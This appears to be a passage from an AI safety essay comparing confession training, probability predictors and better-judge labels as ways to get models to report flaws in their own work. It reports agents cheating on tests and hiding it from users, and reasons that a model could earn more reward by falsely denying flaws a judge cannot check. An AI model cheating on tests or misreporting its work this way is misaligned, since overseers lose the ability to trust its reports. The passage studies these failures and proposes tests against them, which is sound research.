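Agents that cheat usually recognize it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that in 454 of 467 episodes (97%) in which an AI agent cheated on a test, its reasoning noted that the test contradicted the specification. Models differed greatly in how much of this they admitted to the user. For cheating, then, the main obstacle is reporting, which confession training addresses directly. But the 97% figure doesn't apply to mistakes in general, because an agent that unknowingly misread the specification would hardly count as cheating.

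Models recognize ordinary errors less consistently. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave models a chance to revise their answers. On a test with objective answers, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model. On film reviews, where the judgment was subjective, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6, so some models were slightly more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. Judging a research idea or a safety argument is probably closer to the film review task.

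The reward can also fail to favor honesty when the model does know about a flaw. If a judge would notice a subtle flaw only 2% of the time but would understand an honest explanation of it 90% of the time, a false denial succeeds 98% of the time and earns more reward than honesty. Confessions are well suited to obvious cheating because admissions are easy to verify and denials are risky. When people can't check for a flaw, admissions are hard to verify and denials are less risky. Barak and colleagues hope to train confessions across all of OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning, since the judge needs no answer key. That would give the model far more practice at reporting honestly, but also more chances to learn what the judge misses.

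### One flaw, three methods

Suppose a system has written a program that contains a security flaw. The table shows what each method would produce if it worked as intended, depending on what the system knows.

| What the system knows | Confession | Predictor | Better-judge label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows of the flaw, and a judge could confirm it | Admits it | High probability of a flaw | Reports it |
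| It knows of the flaw, but no judge could confirm it | May deny it, since denial can pay better | High probability, if "flaw" kept its ordinary meaning | Reports it, if the imagined judge would see it |
| It thinks a flaw is 30% likely | Can list the doubt | 30% | Probably reports no flaw |
| It is sure there is no flaw | Reports none | Low probability | Reports none |

OpenAI's results support the confession entry in the first row, and the addition experiment gives weaker support to the label entry in that row. The entries in the predictor column are still only predictions. In theory, the predictor is the most attractive method because it would report a 30% doubt as 30%, which neither of the other methods guarantees. It also depends most heavily on calibration holding in cases nobody can check.

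None of the methods helps with the case in the last row. If the faults that remain in stronger systems are increasingly ones the systems don't notice, they will confess to fewer faults, and developers could mistake this for better behavior.

Developers can test each assumption separately before relying on it. For confessions, they can plant flaws of varying subtlety in the model's work and measure how many it finds when it has no reason to hide them. For the labels, they can train with weak judges and check whether the model predicts the withheld verdicts of stronger judges. For the predictor, they can withhold measurements that settle a claim and compare the predictor's probabilities with the results, especially on questions where the experts were wrong.
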